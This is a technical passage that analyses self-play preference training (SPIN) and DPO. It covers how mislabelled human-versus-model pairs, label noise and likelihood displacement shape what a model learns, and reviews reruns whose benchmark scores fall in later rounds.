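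The cancellation depends on the sampling temperature, a setting that sharpens or flattens a model's probabilities before it picks a token. A temperature of 1 leaves the probabilities unchanged, and near 0 the model almost always picks the most likely token. If the developer sampled the rejected responses near temperature 0, the model in the example would produce the excellent answer every time. The three changes would then be proportional to +0.20, +0.70 and −0.90, so training would push the excellent answer down almost twice as fast.

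Reusing old samples also prevents the cancellation. In SPIN's later iterations, half of the pairs contain the previous model's responses, which the current model no longer generates at the same rates. Those pairs also push the model away from its predecessor.

SPIN is equivalent to SFT only for the first step. After that, the model has changed but the rejected samples have not, and each pair gets its own weight. This may explain why the first round of SPIN raised the model's benchmark average while another pass of SFT lowered it.

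### Average quality and single answers

A model that matches its demonstrators still beats many of their demonstrations. If both produce responses in the example's proportions of 20%, 70% and 10%, the model's response is better than the demonstration in 23% of pairs, worse in 23% and equally good in the rest. A developer who always prefers the demonstration therefore mislabels the 23% of pairs in which the model's response is better. The average update is nonetheless zero, because the mislabelled pairs cancel out the correctly labelled ones.

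Because of this symmetry, if a model matched its dataset, an accurate judge would rate its responses as equal to or better than the dataset's on at least half of the prompts. Yang and colleagues reported only about 30% for SPIN, so the models had probably not yet caught up with the dataset. Matching it more closely would probably still have improved the models' average answer, even though many individual labels were wrong.

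Pure imitation puts a firm limit on a model's average reward. In *Transcendence*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) consider a group of experts, one of whom is chosen at random to answer each prompt. With unlimited data, a learner that minimizes the SFT loss becomes an equal mix of the experts, so its average reward is the average of theirs, and at least one expert does as well or better. This holds for any reward and any set of test prompts. Under these assumptions, pure imitation reaches only the annotators' average, not the skill of the best annotators, which Touvron and colleagues described as the cap on an SFT model.

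The proof depends on assigning prompts to demonstrators at random. If physicians answer the medical questions and lawyers the legal ones, a model that imitates both could beat any one of them on a mixed test, but it still wouldn't beat the physicians on medicine.

### Averaging out errors

Zhang, Zhu and colleagues also prove that a model can outperform every expert who produced its data if it samples at a low temperature. The model's probabilities reflect how often the experts choose each answer, so picking the most likely answer works like a majority vote. In the simplest case, one expert gives the best answer most of the time and a random answer otherwise. The best answer is then the most common, so a model that always picks it avoids the expert's mistakes. The proof also covers several experts who each know a different subject and guess on the rest.

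To test this, they trained chess models with 50 million parameters on games from the website Lichess. Each model learned only from the written moves of games between players below a certain rating, without the rules or a view of the board. Each model then played 100 games against each of three levels of the chess engine Stockfish. A model lost the game if it failed to produce a legal move in five attempts.

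At a temperature of 0.001, the models trained on players rated up to 1000 and up to 1300 both played at about 1500. The model trained on players rated up to 1500 did not exceed its data. Zhang and colleagues argue that this is because weaker players' mistakes vary more. They write that one can treat a 1000-rated player as a noisy 1500-rated player, but not a 1500-rated player as a noisy 2000-rated one. As evidence, they report that players in the datasets with lower rating limits chose more varied moves, though they could measure this only in positions that occur often.

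The gain from low-temperature sampling came mostly from a few positions in each game. Compared with normal sampling, low temperature raised the model's estimated chance of winning by an average of 2.15 percentage points per move, and by more than 5 in some positions. At low temperature, the model chose Stockfish's top move 29.6% of the time, up from 22.6%. The comparison with human players is indirect, because the researchers estimated Stockfish's rating from games against bots trained to imitate people.

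Low-temperature sampling works well only if the model's most common answer is the best one, or at least a very good one. If the model in the example has learned the demonstrators' mix, a low temperature makes it give the fair answer every time, which raises its average from 0.45 to 0.5. But before the SPIN round its most common answer was the excellent one, so a low temperature would have given it a perfect average. Even with the most favourable sampling, self-play would have halved the model's score. If the demonstrators' most common answer were poor, a low temperature would make the model worse than the demonstrators.

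Zhang and colleagues themselves say that removing errors in this way is no evidence that a model can find solutions beyond a human expert.

### Favouring the demonstrations a model finds likely

A developer can build a similar preference for common answers into training. *Text Generation by Learning from Demonstrations* (Pang and He, 2020) introduces GOLD, a method that reweights the SFT gradient. SFT gives every demonstration token equal weight. GOLD multiplies each token's contribution by the probability the current model gives it and by an estimate of how likely a person would be to write the text that follows, so unusual tokens have little effect on training.

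Pang and He describe this as giving up recall for precision. A model with high recall can produce everything its demonstrators might write, including the bad parts, while one with high precision produces fewer kinds of output but makes them reliably good. In one test of writing questions about a passage, GOLD produced better questions, raising their overlap with human-written ones from 14.2 to 16.1 on BLEU, a standard score. It also made the model much worse at imitation. Perplexity, which is higher when a model assigns lower probability to unseen human text, rose from 29 to 158.

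Crowdworkers also preferred GOLD's output to text from models trained in the ordinary way. They compared 200 pairs for each of three tasks, and GOLD won 38.0% to 28.5% on questions, 37.5% to 24.5% on CNN/DailyMail summaries and 35.0% to 21.5% on XSUM summaries, with the rest tied. The workers compared models with each other, not with people, so these results don't show that GOLD wrote better than the people who wrote its data. For the summaries, the workers didn't see the article and chose the summary closer in meaning to the human reference. XSUM's references are often unfaithful to the article.

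GOLD assumes that the demonstrations the model already finds likely are the good ones. For a model that has picked up its annotators' commonest habits, this may be false. If GOLD worked on whole answers and gave all demonstrations the same reward, it would maximize

$$\sum_y p_{\text{data}}(y\mid x)\,p_\theta(y\mid x),$$

which is largest when the model always gives the demonstrators' commonest answer. In the example, that would lift a model that copies the demonstrators from 0.45 to 0.5, but it would pull the better model down from 0.775 to 0.5. Pang and He define quality as how likely a person would be to write the output, so a text better than people usually write can't get credit for it.

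Pang and He also cite a finding that limits how far the chess result applies to text. When researchers searched for a translation model's most probable output, they got empty translations. A chess player chooses among a few dozen moves, but a page of advice can be worded in so many ways that the most likely wording may be useless. Following the majority of experts would only help if they voted on something broader than exact wording.

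### Weak labels and strong models

Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, studied teachers that are much weaker than their students. At OpenAI, they fine-tuned small models on correct answers, had them label new examples, and trained much larger models on those imperfect labels. For comparison, they also trained the large models on correct labels. They measured success by the share of the gap between teacher and student that training on weak labels closed:

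$$\text{gap recovered} = \frac{\text{student with weak labels}-\text{weak teacher}}{\text{student with correct labels}-\text{weak teacher}}.$$

A student that only copies its teacher scores 0, and one that does as well as if it had seen correct labels scores 1.

The students beat their teachers in almost every test. On 22 language classification datasets, they recovered more than 20% of the gap even with very weak teachers, and the largest students often recovered more than half. On chess puzzles, students recovered almost none of the gap with the weakest teachers, but more than 40% when teacher and student were close in size. On data for training ChatGPT's reward models, the task closest to preference training, they usually recovered only about 10%.

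Burns and colleagues point out that with infinite training data the student should imitate its teacher perfectly, and the recovered share would be zero. The students did better because they trained briefly on limited data and already knew much of the task from pretraining, so the labels mainly had to indicate which task to do.

When the student was much larger than the teacher, its accuracy often rose and then fell during the first pass through the dataset, as it began to learn the teacher's errors. Stopping training when accuracy peaked would have recovered about 5 percentage points more of the gap for reward modelling. But finding the peak required the correct labels, which a developer with only weak labels doesn't have.

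Burns and colleagues also added a term to the loss that rewards the student for being confident in its own prediction, even when that prediction contradicts the label. On the language datasets, with the largest student and the weakest teacher, the term raised the median share recovered from about 25% to nearly 80%. It helped less, and sometimes hurt, when the student and teacher were close in size. SPIN does nearly the opposite by always marking the model's own responses as rejected.

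Later theory supports the warning about long training. *The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) proves that, under certain assumptions, a student trained on numerical predictions outperforms its teacher by at least the amount by which the two disagree. If the student learns to copy the teacher perfectly, the two no longer disagree, and the guaranteed improvement falls to zero.

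These results are encouraging for a developer whose model already writes better than its annotators, but they may not carry over to training on demonstrations. Most of these experiments used yes-or-no labels, from which the student model could learn little about its teacher's habits. A demonstration is a whole text, so the model can also learn its writer's tone, length and omissions.

Burns and colleagues found that large student models had difficulty imitating small models' errors, and that the largest students copied fewer of them. But they also caution that people's errors may be much easier to copy, because language models learn in pretraining from an enormous amount of text that people wrote, a lot of it hurried and careless.

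### Rankings among demonstrations

The cases so far use demonstrations without information about which are better. *Extrapolating Beyond Suboptimal Demonstrations via Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Observations* (Brown, Goo and colleagues, 2019) adds that information. Inverse reinforcement learning infers a reward from someone's behaviour, usually by looking for one under which the demonstrations are nearly optimal. A learner that follows such a reward does about as well as the demonstrator. In the paper's method, T-REX, someone ranks the demonstrations from worst to best, and a network learns a reward that gives higher totals to higher-ranked ones. Reinforcement learning then trains a new agent on that reward.

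The reward network uses the same Bradley–Terry loss as a reward model for text, with each demonstration's total reward in place of a response's score. Ranking the demonstrations also rules out trivial reward functions, such as zero everywhere, which would make any demonstration optimal but can't explain why one is better than another.

Brown and colleagues tested T-REX on simulated robots that had to run forwards and on Atari games. For the robot demonstrations, they trained a software agent with the true reward, saved 100 versions of it during training, and recorded a run by each. They then gave T-REX only some of the worst runs, in one case just nine, ranked by their true scores. The agents trained with T-REX often scored more than twice as high as the best demonstration they had learned from.

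The method needs a roughly correct ranking of the demonstrations, although it tolerated a good deal of noise. The learner must also be able to try behaviour that nobody demonstrated, which is easy in a simulator and fairly easy for a model that writes text. The most doubtful assumption is that whatever made one demonstration better than another keeps making behaviour better beyond the range of the demonstrations. This probably holds for a robot that has to run fast. But if the demonstrations are text and include only poor and fair answers, and the fair ones are longer, a reward learned from them could favour length without limit.

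If the demonstrations include some excellent answers, the reward model has to extrapolate much less. In the example, a correct ranking would put the excellent answer first, and reinforcement learning could make the model give it every time, even though only one demonstrator in ten wrote it. The Reddit results fit this explanation. A small model trained on comparisons wrote better summaries than the users' own, while a much larger model trained only by imitation did not. However, the comparisons in that case also included summaries written by models.

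Pairs that place a human demonstration above a model sample are rankings too, but their order depends only on who wrote each text. Chen and colleagues prove in their second theorem that the best reward a model can learn from these pairs is $\log(p_{\text{data}}/p_{\theta_t})$, which is high for text that people write more often than the model does. A poor answer can therefore receive as high a reward as an excellent one.

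## What a mislabelled pair teaches the model

SPIN labels the refusal to review a clothing purchase as chosen and the model's detailed review of a blue blouse as rejected, and DPO trains on that pair like any other.

### One pair through the gradient

Suppose the model refuses this prompt 10% of the time, writes a detailed review 60% of the time, and gives a vague reply of a line or two the other 30%. It has one adjustable number for each kind of answer, and a softmax turns these numbers into probabilities. The pair's margin $m$, the quantity inside $\sigma$ in the DPO loss, is $\beta$ times the difference between the two log ratios. The margin starts at zero, and the weight on the pair is $\sigma(-m)$. With $\beta = 1$ and a step size of 1, each update raises the refusal's number by $\sigma(-m)$, lowers the detailed review's number by the same amount, and leaves the vague reply's number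 unchanged.

| Updates so far | Refusal (chosen) | Detailed review (rejected) | Vague reply | Margin | Size of next push |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.10 | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 0.20 | 0.44 | 0.36 | 1.00 | 0.27 |
| 3 | 0.33 | 0.29 | 0.38 | 1.89 | 0.13 |
| 10 | 0.51 | 0.15 | 0.34 | 3.02 | 0.05 |

After ten updates the model refuses half the time and has nearly stopped writing reviews. By then the push is a tenth of its original size. It shrinks as the model fits the label, whether or not the label is correct. SPIN replaces the reference model after every round, which resets the margin to zero. If the next round pairs the same refusal with another good review, the push returns to full strength.

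The push fades more slowly when $\beta$ is smaller. Among studies of label noise, *Impact of Preference Noise on the Alignment Performance of Generative Language Models* (Gao, Alon and Metzler, 2024) uses $\beta = 0.5$, and *PLC-DPO* (Cho, Ahn and Yun, 2026) uses $\beta = 0.01$. The push falls from 0.50 to 0.12 when the margin reaches 2. With $\beta = 0.5$, the difference between the two log ratios has to grow by 4 to reach that margin, which could happen if each token of a 300-token review became about 1% less likely. With $\beta = 0.01$, the difference has to grow by 200, so each token would have to become about half as likely, and the push barely fades in a single pass through the data.

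Mislabelled pairs can also get more weight than correct ones. If the rest of the data has taught the model to attempt writing tasks, its margin on the blouse pair may drop to −2 before it reaches that pair, and the push is then 0.88 instead of 0.50. Meanwhile, pairs the model already ranks as labelled stop contributing as their margins grow. *On the Sparsity of Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) reports this for GPT-2 Medium, a small older model, trained on 100 pairs. Late in training, much of the remaining gradient comes from pairs the model still ranks against their labels, and some of these may be pairs with wrong labels.

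### Random errors and errors that follow the source

This extra weight does limited damage when the errors are random. Suppose someone flips 30% of the labels by chance, and the model can't tell which ones. Across many similar pairs, the correct labels push the margin up with a total force of $0.7\,\sigma(-m)$ and the flipped ones push it down with $0.3\,\sigma(m)$. The two balance at

$$m = \ln\frac{0.7}{0.3} \approx 0.85.$$

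Each flipped pair pushes the model more than twice as hard as each correct one, but there are fewer flipped pairs, so the model still learns to prefer the better response. Random flips weaken every preference without reversing any, even when readers disagree. If a share $q$ of readers prefers a response, the model fits $0.3 + 0.4q$, so an 80% preference becomes 62%.

Some developers weaken preferences like this on purpose. In Kim, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *Spread Preference Annotation*, a model labels its own pairs, and training then softens the labels it is least confident about by giving weight $1-\alpha$ to the label and $\alpha$ to its opposite. That loss is lowest when the model predicts the labelled preference with probability $1-\alpha$, exactly as it would be if someone had flipped a share $\alpha$ of the labels at random. (The equivalence fails if the model sees the data often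 enough to memorize individual pairs.)

Now suppose the human response is always chosen but is worse on 30% of the prompts, so 30% of the pairs are mislabelled. The labels no longer contradict one another, because a single rule, "prefer the human response", predicts all of them. Human text is often recognisable by its typos, short answers, plain formatting or characteristic way of refusing. Let $b$ be the weight of these features in the model's implied reward, and $a$ the weight of quality. The margin is then $b+a$ where the human response is better and $b-a$ where it is worse.

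At the first step, every pair pushes $b$ up, with an average push of 0.5. For $a$, 70% of pairs push up and 30% push down, so the average push is only $0.5\times(0.7-0.3) = 0.2$. As training continues, $b$ can grow without limit, because a larger $b$ lowers the loss on every pair, but $a$ settles at $\tfrac{1}{2}\ln(7/3)\approx 0.42$. Once $b$ is larger than $a$, the model ranks the human response higher in every pair, including the 30% where it is worse. If the human response were worse on 70% of prompts, $a$ would settle at −0.42, and higher quality would lower a response's score.

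The training loss doesn't reveal this. If 30% of the labels are flipped at random, the average loss can't fall below 0.61 unless the model memorizes the flips, but if the labels follow the source, it can fall to nearly zero, which looks like excellent training.

Wang, Chen and colleagues (2025) saw something similar in *More is Less*. They trained six open models of 7 to 8 billion parameters with DPO, on pairs built in several ways from the same 10,000 prompts. In one version, GPT-4o's response was always chosen over the model's own. In another, the model wrote several responses and a reward model picked the best and the worst. The loss dropped almost to zero within the first few steps with GPT-4o's responses, but it stayed fairly high and declined slowly when both responses were the model's own. A simple linear classifier could separate GPT-4o's responses from the model's by a wide margin.

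When the prompts concerned safety, it was also easier to get harmful answers from the models trained on source labels than from those trained on their own responses. Wang, Chen and colleagues conclude that the models had learned surface features of the chosen text instead of what makes an answer safe. Average scores on five general benchmarks hardly differed between the methods, but some individual scores differed more. One Mistral model scored 0.37 on MMLU after training on GPT-4o's responses, compared with 0.47 after training on the dataset's original pairs.

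GPT-4o's responses were presumably better than those of a 7-billion-parameter model, so most of these labels were probably right. A source label can therefore teach the wrong lesson even when it is correct. Pairing "human-chosen" responses with the model's own also gave poor safety results, but other models had written the "human-chosen" responses, so the study did not test text written by people. The evidence that surface features caused the harm is also indirect, because the comparison changed both the content of the chosen responses and how easy they were to recognize.

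### Experiments with wrong labels

Gao and colleagues measured how random labelling errors affect DPO on two tasks, summarizing Reddit posts and answering in a dialogue. For each task, they trained an 11-billion-parameter reward model to serve as the ground truth. A fine-tuned 770-million-parameter model wrote eight responses to each prompt, which they grouped into four pairs. They then labelled the pairs with error rates between 5% and 50%, ran DPO, and counted how often the reward model preferred the resulting model's responses to those of the model they had started from.

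Below a 30% error rate, raising the error rate by ten points lowered the win rate by less than ten points. Above 40%, the same increase lowered it by 20 to 30 points. DPO still improved the model with 45% of the labels wrong, but made it slightly worse at 50%, where the labels carry no information. Errors concentrated on close pairs did about as much harm as errors spread evenly. Raising $\beta$, which keeps the model closer to its reference, did not help and sometimes hurt.

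Cho and colleagues flipped between 5% and 30% of the labels in UltraFeedback, a dataset of ranked model responses, and trained a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model with several variants of DPO meant to cope with unreliable labels. The table gives four variants' win rates against ordinary DPO trained on the unflipped labels:

| Variant | 5% flipped | 10% | 20% | 30% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| rDPO | 49% | 47% | 35% | 27% |
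| γ-PO | 52% | 49% | 44% | 31% |
| Dr.DPO | 51% | 46% | 43% | 34% |
| RE-PO | 47% | 48% | 41% | 39% |

The table has no row for ordinary DPO on flipped labels, so it doesn't show how much these variants helped. With only 80 prompts in the test set, differences of a few points are meaningless. But the fall between 10% and 30% is too large and consistent to be chance.

We can't reliably infer from these results how much a 30% mislabelling rate would harm self-play. Gao and colleagues cite SPIN's labels as a real case that their random flips imitate, but both responses in each of their pairs came from the same model, so there was no mark of the source to learn. Source labels could do more harm than random flips at the same error rate, because their errors all push the model in the same direction. They could also do less harm, or even help, if the marks of human text happen to be good habits.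 The experiments do show that a model can still improve when trained on a dataset with many wrong labels, as long as the errors are unrelated to who wrote the text.

Wang, Zhao and colleagues at Meta (2025) tested a closer match in *Preference Optimization with Multi-Sample Comparisons*. They had Llama 3 models with 70 billion and 8 billion parameters each answer the same prompts five times, and always marked the larger model's answers as chosen. For a fifth of the data, they also had GPT-4o choose. Models trained on the source labels did significantly worse than models trained on GPT-4o's labels. This is direct evidence that labelling by source can make a model worse, but both sets of answers came from the same model family, and GPT-4o also judged the paper's Alpaca tests, which would favour models trained on its preferences.

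Wang, Zhao and colleagues reduced that harm by comparing groups of answers instead of single ones, replacing each log ratio in the DPO loss with its average over the group. The better writer is more likely to win a comparison of group averages than a comparison of single answers. If the quality gap follows a bell curve and the larger model wins 70% of single comparisons, it would win about 88% of comparisons between groups of five. With GPT-4o's labels, larger groups gave no advantage.

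Group comparisons need several answers per prompt from both the demonstrator and the model, and most datasets contain only one human demonstration per prompt. They would also make the labels wrong more often once the model is better on average. If the demonstrator's answer is better on 30% of prompts, the demonstrator's group would be better in only about 12% of comparisons between groups of five. A label that always favours the demonstrator would then be wrong 88% of the time instead of 70%.

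Cho and colleagues also found weak chosen text in a dataset whose labels they had not flipped. When they trained a model on HH-RLHF, an older dataset of dialogues, every method eventually made the model worse. They attributed this to the dataset's responses being worse than what the model could already write. Even at its best checkpoint, every method except their own scored below the starting model. Models also wrote the responses in HH-RLHF, and people compared them, so most of the labels may be right even if the chosen responses are poor examples to learn from.

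### When the chosen response loses probability too

In the blouse example, each kind of answer has its own adjustable number, so training can raise one and lower another independently. In a real model, all responses share the same parameters, so lowering the probability of one often lowers the probability of others. The DPO loss depends only on the gap between the log-probabilities of the two responses, so it can fall while both responses become less likely, as long as the rejected one's log-probability falls faster.

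Training a model to prefer a response can lower the probability of that response, which Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) call likelihood displacement in *Unintentional Unalignment*. They trained models on a single prompt with one-token responses. Training Llama-3-8B to prefer "Yes" to "No" lowered the probability of "Yes" from 0.99 to 0.03, and harmless variants such as "yes" replaced it. Training the one-billion-parameter OLMo to prefer "No" to "Never" lowered the probability of "No" from 0.85 to 0.01, and "Yes", the opposite answer, was among the tokens that gained most.

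As an example, suppose the model stores two numbers for each token, one for how negative it is and one for how emphatic, with (1, 0) for "No", (1.2, 1) for "Never" and (−1, 0) for "Yes". It scores a token by multiplying these numbers by the matching numbers in its internal state and adding the results. Training moves that state along "No" minus "Never", which is (−0.2, −1), so the scores change by −1.24 for "Never", −0.2 for "No" and +0.2 for "Yes". "No" has gained on "Never", as the label requires, but "Yes" has gained on both. Subtracting one negative word from the other cancels most of the meaning they share, so the remaining direction has little to do with saying no.

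The same thing happens with whole responses. Razin and colleagues used DPO to train two models to refuse unsafe requests, using pairs of each model's own responses. In over 70% of the pairs, both responses were refusals. After training, Llama-3-8B-Instruct refused 33.4% of the training prompts, down from 74.4%, and Gemma-2B-IT refused 54.8%, down from 80.5%.

Displacement was worst for pairs whose responses had similar internal representations. In those pairs the rejected response was often the longer one, as is common when a crowdworker's short answer is paired with a model's long one. But displacement isn't inevitable for human-written demonstrations. *Reinforcement Learning for Scalable and Trustworthy Intelligent Systems* (2026) summarizes an argument that DPO must lower the chosen response's probability, because the average log ratio between the trained model and its reference is minus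 a KL divergence and so can't be positive. That average is over responses drawn from the reference model, however, and a demonstration comes from somewhere else, so its probability can rise.

Later work finds the effect in many settings. Over 1,000 passes through the data in the GPT-2 experiment, the average log-probability of the chosen responses fell from −247 to −308, and that of the rejected responses fell from −259 to −437. *ACPO* (2026) shows that in a model that handles images and text, the chosen response's implied reward rises briefly and then falls steadily. *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences* (2026) cites eleven papers that report the effect.

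If the chosen text is the worse one, displacement keeps the model from learning to produce it. But the better response loses even more probability, so some third response has to gain. *Gradient-Gated DPO* (2026) finds that probability concentrates on outputs the model was already confident in. For the blouse prompt, that could be another detailed review in slightly different words, and the wrong label would then have done little damage. It could also be an output nobody intended. When Wang, Zhao and colleagues trained Llama 3 to pick random numbers evenly within a range, it tended to produce numbers outside the range unless they added an SFT term to the loss. None of these experiments deliberately marked the worse response as chosen and then tracked where the probability went.

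### The same demonstration in supervised fine-tuning

SFT on the refusal alone would also teach the model to refuse. In the example, its first update changes the three numbers by +0.9 for the refusal, −0.6 for the detailed review and −0.3 for the vague reply. The fair comparison is at the point where both methods have raised the refusal to 51%:

| | Refusal | Detailed review | Vague reply |
|---|---|---|---|
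| Before training | 0.10 | 0.60 | 0.30 |
| After SFT | 0.51 | 0.28 | 0.21 |
| After DPO | 0.51 | 0.15 | 0.34 |

With SFT, the good answer loses probability only because the refusal gains it. DPO lowers the good answer's probability directly, and some of that probability goes to the vague reply. When both methods teach the model to refuse equally often, DPO leaves the good answer with about half as much probability as SFT does.

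Across a whole dataset, this difference appears only after the first step of a self-play round, since SPIN's first step matches SFT's on average.

SFT's updates on a text shrink only as the model comes to give that text a high probability, so enough passes through the data will make the model reproduce the bad demonstration. DPO's updates shrink once the gap between the two responses is wide enough, even if the demonstration is still unlikely. SFT is therefore more likely to teach the model a bad answer, while DPO is more likely to make it unlearn a good one.

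Adding an SFT term to the DPO loss is a common remedy for displacement. In the refusal experiments, Razin and colleagues found that it prevented the drop in refusals, though discarding the pairs with the most similar responses worked better. The SFT term keeps the chosen response probable, which helps only if that response is the better one. If the pair is mislabelled, the SFT term removes any protection displacement gave. Both terms then train the model towards the worse text, the DPO term by favouring it over the model's own answer and the SFT term by raising its probability directly.

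## Why scores fall in later rounds of self-play

SPIN replaces its reference model after every round, so a prompt with a wrong label pushes the model at full strength each time. If those pushes did serious harm, benchmark scores would rise while the model still had something to learn from the dataset, then fall. Two research groups have rerun SPIN and found roughly that pattern, but they disagree about the cause, and the drops are so small that they could partly be chance.

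### The scores, round by round

Chen and colleagues averaged their model's scores on the six tests in Hugging Face's Open LLM Leaderboard, which cover science questions, common sense, general knowledge, school maths and common misconceptions. Yang and colleagues reran SPIN on Zephyr-7B, a fine-tuned 7-billion-parameter model like Chen's, and on a 3-billion-parameter Llama. *SPACE* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2025), from Nanjing University and Alibaba, reports reruns on Zephyr-7B and on Mistral-7B, the pretrained model behind Zephyr. *Triplets Better Than Pairs*, from the same group, contains another Zephyr-7B run. The table gives average scores in per cent. Iteration 0 is the model after one round of self-play.

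| SPIN run | Start | Iter. 0 | Iter. 1 | Iter. 2 | Iter. 3 | Iter. 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chen and colleagues, Zephyr-7B | 58.1 | 60.8 | 62.1 | 63.0 | 63.2 | – |
| Yang and colleagues, Zephyr-7B | 58.7 | 59.6 | 59.0 | 58.6 | 58.6 | – |
| Yang and colleagues, Llama-3.2-3B | 51.4 | 51.6 | 51.9 | 51.8 | 51.7 | – |
| Wang and colleagues, Mistral-7B | 48.4 | 48.5 | 47.8 | 49.3 | 48.6 | 48.6 |
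| Wang and colleagues, Zephyr-7B | 44.9 | 46.7 | 47.5 | 48.3 | 47.8 | 47.3 |
| *Triplets Better Than Pairs*, Zephyr-7B | 38.6 | 40.1 | 39.8 | 41.1 | 40.9 | 40.6 |

The groups averaged different sets of tests, so scores can be compared only within a row. In every rerun, the final score is below the best round's score, by at most about a point. Only Yang and colleagues' Zephyr run ends below its starting score, by a tenth of a point. The best round is iteration 2 in three reruns, iteration 0 in one and iteration 1 in another.

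Scores rose in every round of the original SPIN run, but by less each time (2.66, 1.32, 0.85 and 0.19 points). Chen and colleagues slowed training for iterations 2 and 3 by cutting the learning rate, which sets the size of each training step, to a fifth of its earlier value. At iteration 3 they also raised $\lambda$ from 0.1 to 5.0, on the grounds that the model was close to convergence. The push on a pair drops to about 0.05 once its margin reaches 3. To reach that margin, the chosen response's log ratio has to get 30 ahead of the rejected one's when $\lambda = 0.1$, but only 0.6 ahead when $\lambda = 5.0$. A model trained like this can hardly move in its last round, so the absence of a fall is weak evidence that SPIN is stable.

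The reruns differ in other ways too. Yang and colleagues list one learning rate and one value of $\lambda$ (0.1) for all their training, and used 20,000 prompts instead of 50,000. Chen and colleagues kept the previous round's pairs in the training set from iteration 1 on, while *Triplets Better Than Pairs* used only fresh samples. Every fall in the table comes from a paper that proposes a replacement for SPIN. The numbers may still be accurate, but researchers usually tune their own method more carefully than the one they compare it with.

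### How much of the fall is chance

Some of the largest swings are on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems for which the model has to write out a solution:

| SPIN run | Start | Iter. 0 | Iter. 1 | Iter. 2 | Iter. 3 | Iter. 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chen and colleagues, Zephyr-7B | 26.8 | 35.1 | 35.8 | 38.1 | 39.0 | – |
| Yang and colleagues, Zephyr-7B | 31.8 | 28.9 | 31.6 | 27.6 | 27.5 | – |
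| Wang and colleagues, Mistral-7B | 37.7 | 38.3 | 32.9 | 40.3 | 34.9 | 34.7 |
| Wang and colleagues, Zephyr-7B | 25.9 | 29.3 | 31.1 | 36.6 | 33.6 | 31.7 |
| *Triplets Better Than Pairs*, Zephyr-7B | 25.9 | 30.1 | 32.5 | 36.6 | 33.3 | 35.5 |

In the Mistral run, GSM8K alone accounts for about three quarters of the fall in the ten-test average after iteration 2. The test has 1,319 problems, so a score near 37% has a standard error of about 1.3 points from the choice of problems. The drop from 40.3 to 34.7 is too large for that to explain. But the model's score had already fallen by more than five points at iteration 1 and risen by more than seven at iteration 2. None of the causes that researchers have proposed for a late decline would make a model's arithmetic get worse, recover and get worse again. The more likely cause is randomness in training, such as which samples the model happened to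 draw.

The two Zephyr runs from the Nanjing group allow a rough check. Their scores at iteration 2 are identical to two decimal places on all eight tests shared by the two papers, so the group probably reported one model twice. At the other iterations the scores differ, sometimes by a lot. On IFEval, which tests whether a model follows explicit instructions about format, the score at iteration 4 is 11.75 in *SPACE* and 22.88 in *Triplets Better Than Pairs*. Instruction-following therefore declines after iteration 2 in *SPACE* but improves by more than eight points in *Triplets Better Than Pairs*. Averaged over the eight shared tests, the fall from iteration 2 to iteration 4 is 1.3 points in one paper and 0.3 in the other. Neither paper explains the difference, which could come from training or evaluation and is as large as the falls in question.

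Noisy measurements can also make a plateau look like a peak followed by a decline. If the true score stopped changing after the first round, the last of five measurements would have only a one-in-five chance of being the highest.

Noise in the measurements can't be everything, however. In the same Mistral experiments, Wang and colleagues' own method scored 41.3, 45.4, 45.6, 45.8 and 46.0 on GSM8K over the five rounds. The problems and the starting model were the same, so SPIN's training really does seem to be less steady. The open question is what makes it so. The main candidates, and what each would lead one to expect, are these:

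| Explanation | Proposed by | What one would expect to see |
|---|---|---|
| Mislabelled pairs | Yang and colleagues | Scores suffer most in rounds where the model's samples most often beat the dataset's responses, and better labels prevent the fall |
| An objective that goes flat | Wang and colleagues | Samples come to match the dataset's responses before scores fall |
| Stagnation | Yang and colleagues | Samples hardly change between rounds, and scores level off |
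| Unbounded implied reward | Li and colleagues | The model moves too far, and smaller steps or a larger $\lambda$ prevent the fall |

### Wrong labels

To measure how much the wrong labels cost (up to about 30% of pairs in every round, by their judge's scores), Yang and colleagues ran an ablation, an experiment that adds or removes one part of a method at a time. For each of three rounds they compared plain SPIN with a version in which the higher-scoring response became the chosen one, a version that added noise to the training objective, and a version with both. The figures are averages over six tests, in per cent:

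| Round | Plain SPIN | Relabelled | Noise | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Iteration 1 | 59.0 | 59.7 | 60.2 | 60.4 |
| Iteration 2 | 58.6 | 59.6 | 59.8 | 60.4 |
| Iteration 3 | 58.6 | 58.8 | 59.2 | 59.5 |

Relabelling helped most at iteration 2, by a full point. According to Yang and colleagues, the model's samples also beat the dataset's responses most often in that round, so it had the most wrong labels. This is the best evidence that mislabelled pairs hold self-play back, because the benefit of relabelling rises with the supposed number of wrong labels.

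But about four fifths of that gain came from GSM8K, where plain SPIN had just dropped from 31.6% to 27.6% and the relabelled version scored 32.5%. On the other five tests, relabelling added an average of 0.7 points at iteration 1 and only 0.2 at iteration 2, the reverse of the expected order. GSM8K scores vary so much in every rerun that the apparent link between wrong labels and the benefit of relabelling could easily be due to one bad round.

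Yang and colleagues add noise to the reference model's token scores for the rejected response, using a small added layer that learns how large the noise should be. The noise lowers the probability that the reference gives to the rejected response, so the response's log ratio starts above zero and the pair's margin starts below zero. For example, if the noise lowers the reference's log-probability by 10 and $\lambda = 0.1$, the margin starts at −1 and the weight on the pair is 0.73 instead of 0.50.

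The noise therefore strengthens the effect of every pair on training, including the mislabelled ones. If wrong labels were the main cause of the falling scores, noise without relabelling should have lowered scores further. Instead, it raised the average in all three rounds, each time by more than relabelling did. These are single runs and the differences are a few tenths of a point, so I wouldn't rely much on the ranking. But nothing in the ablation suggests that wrong labels were the larger problem.

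Wang and colleagues' results support the same conclusion. Their method keeps SPIN's source labels, which always mark the dataset's response as preferred, and its average score rose in every round, from 48.4 to 52.4 on Mistral-7B and from 44.9 to 49.0 on Zephyr-7B. The method in *Triplets Better Than Pairs* keeps the same labels, and its score rose from 38.6 to 43.5. Whatever share of the UltraChat labels was wrong, scores still rose under a different loss.

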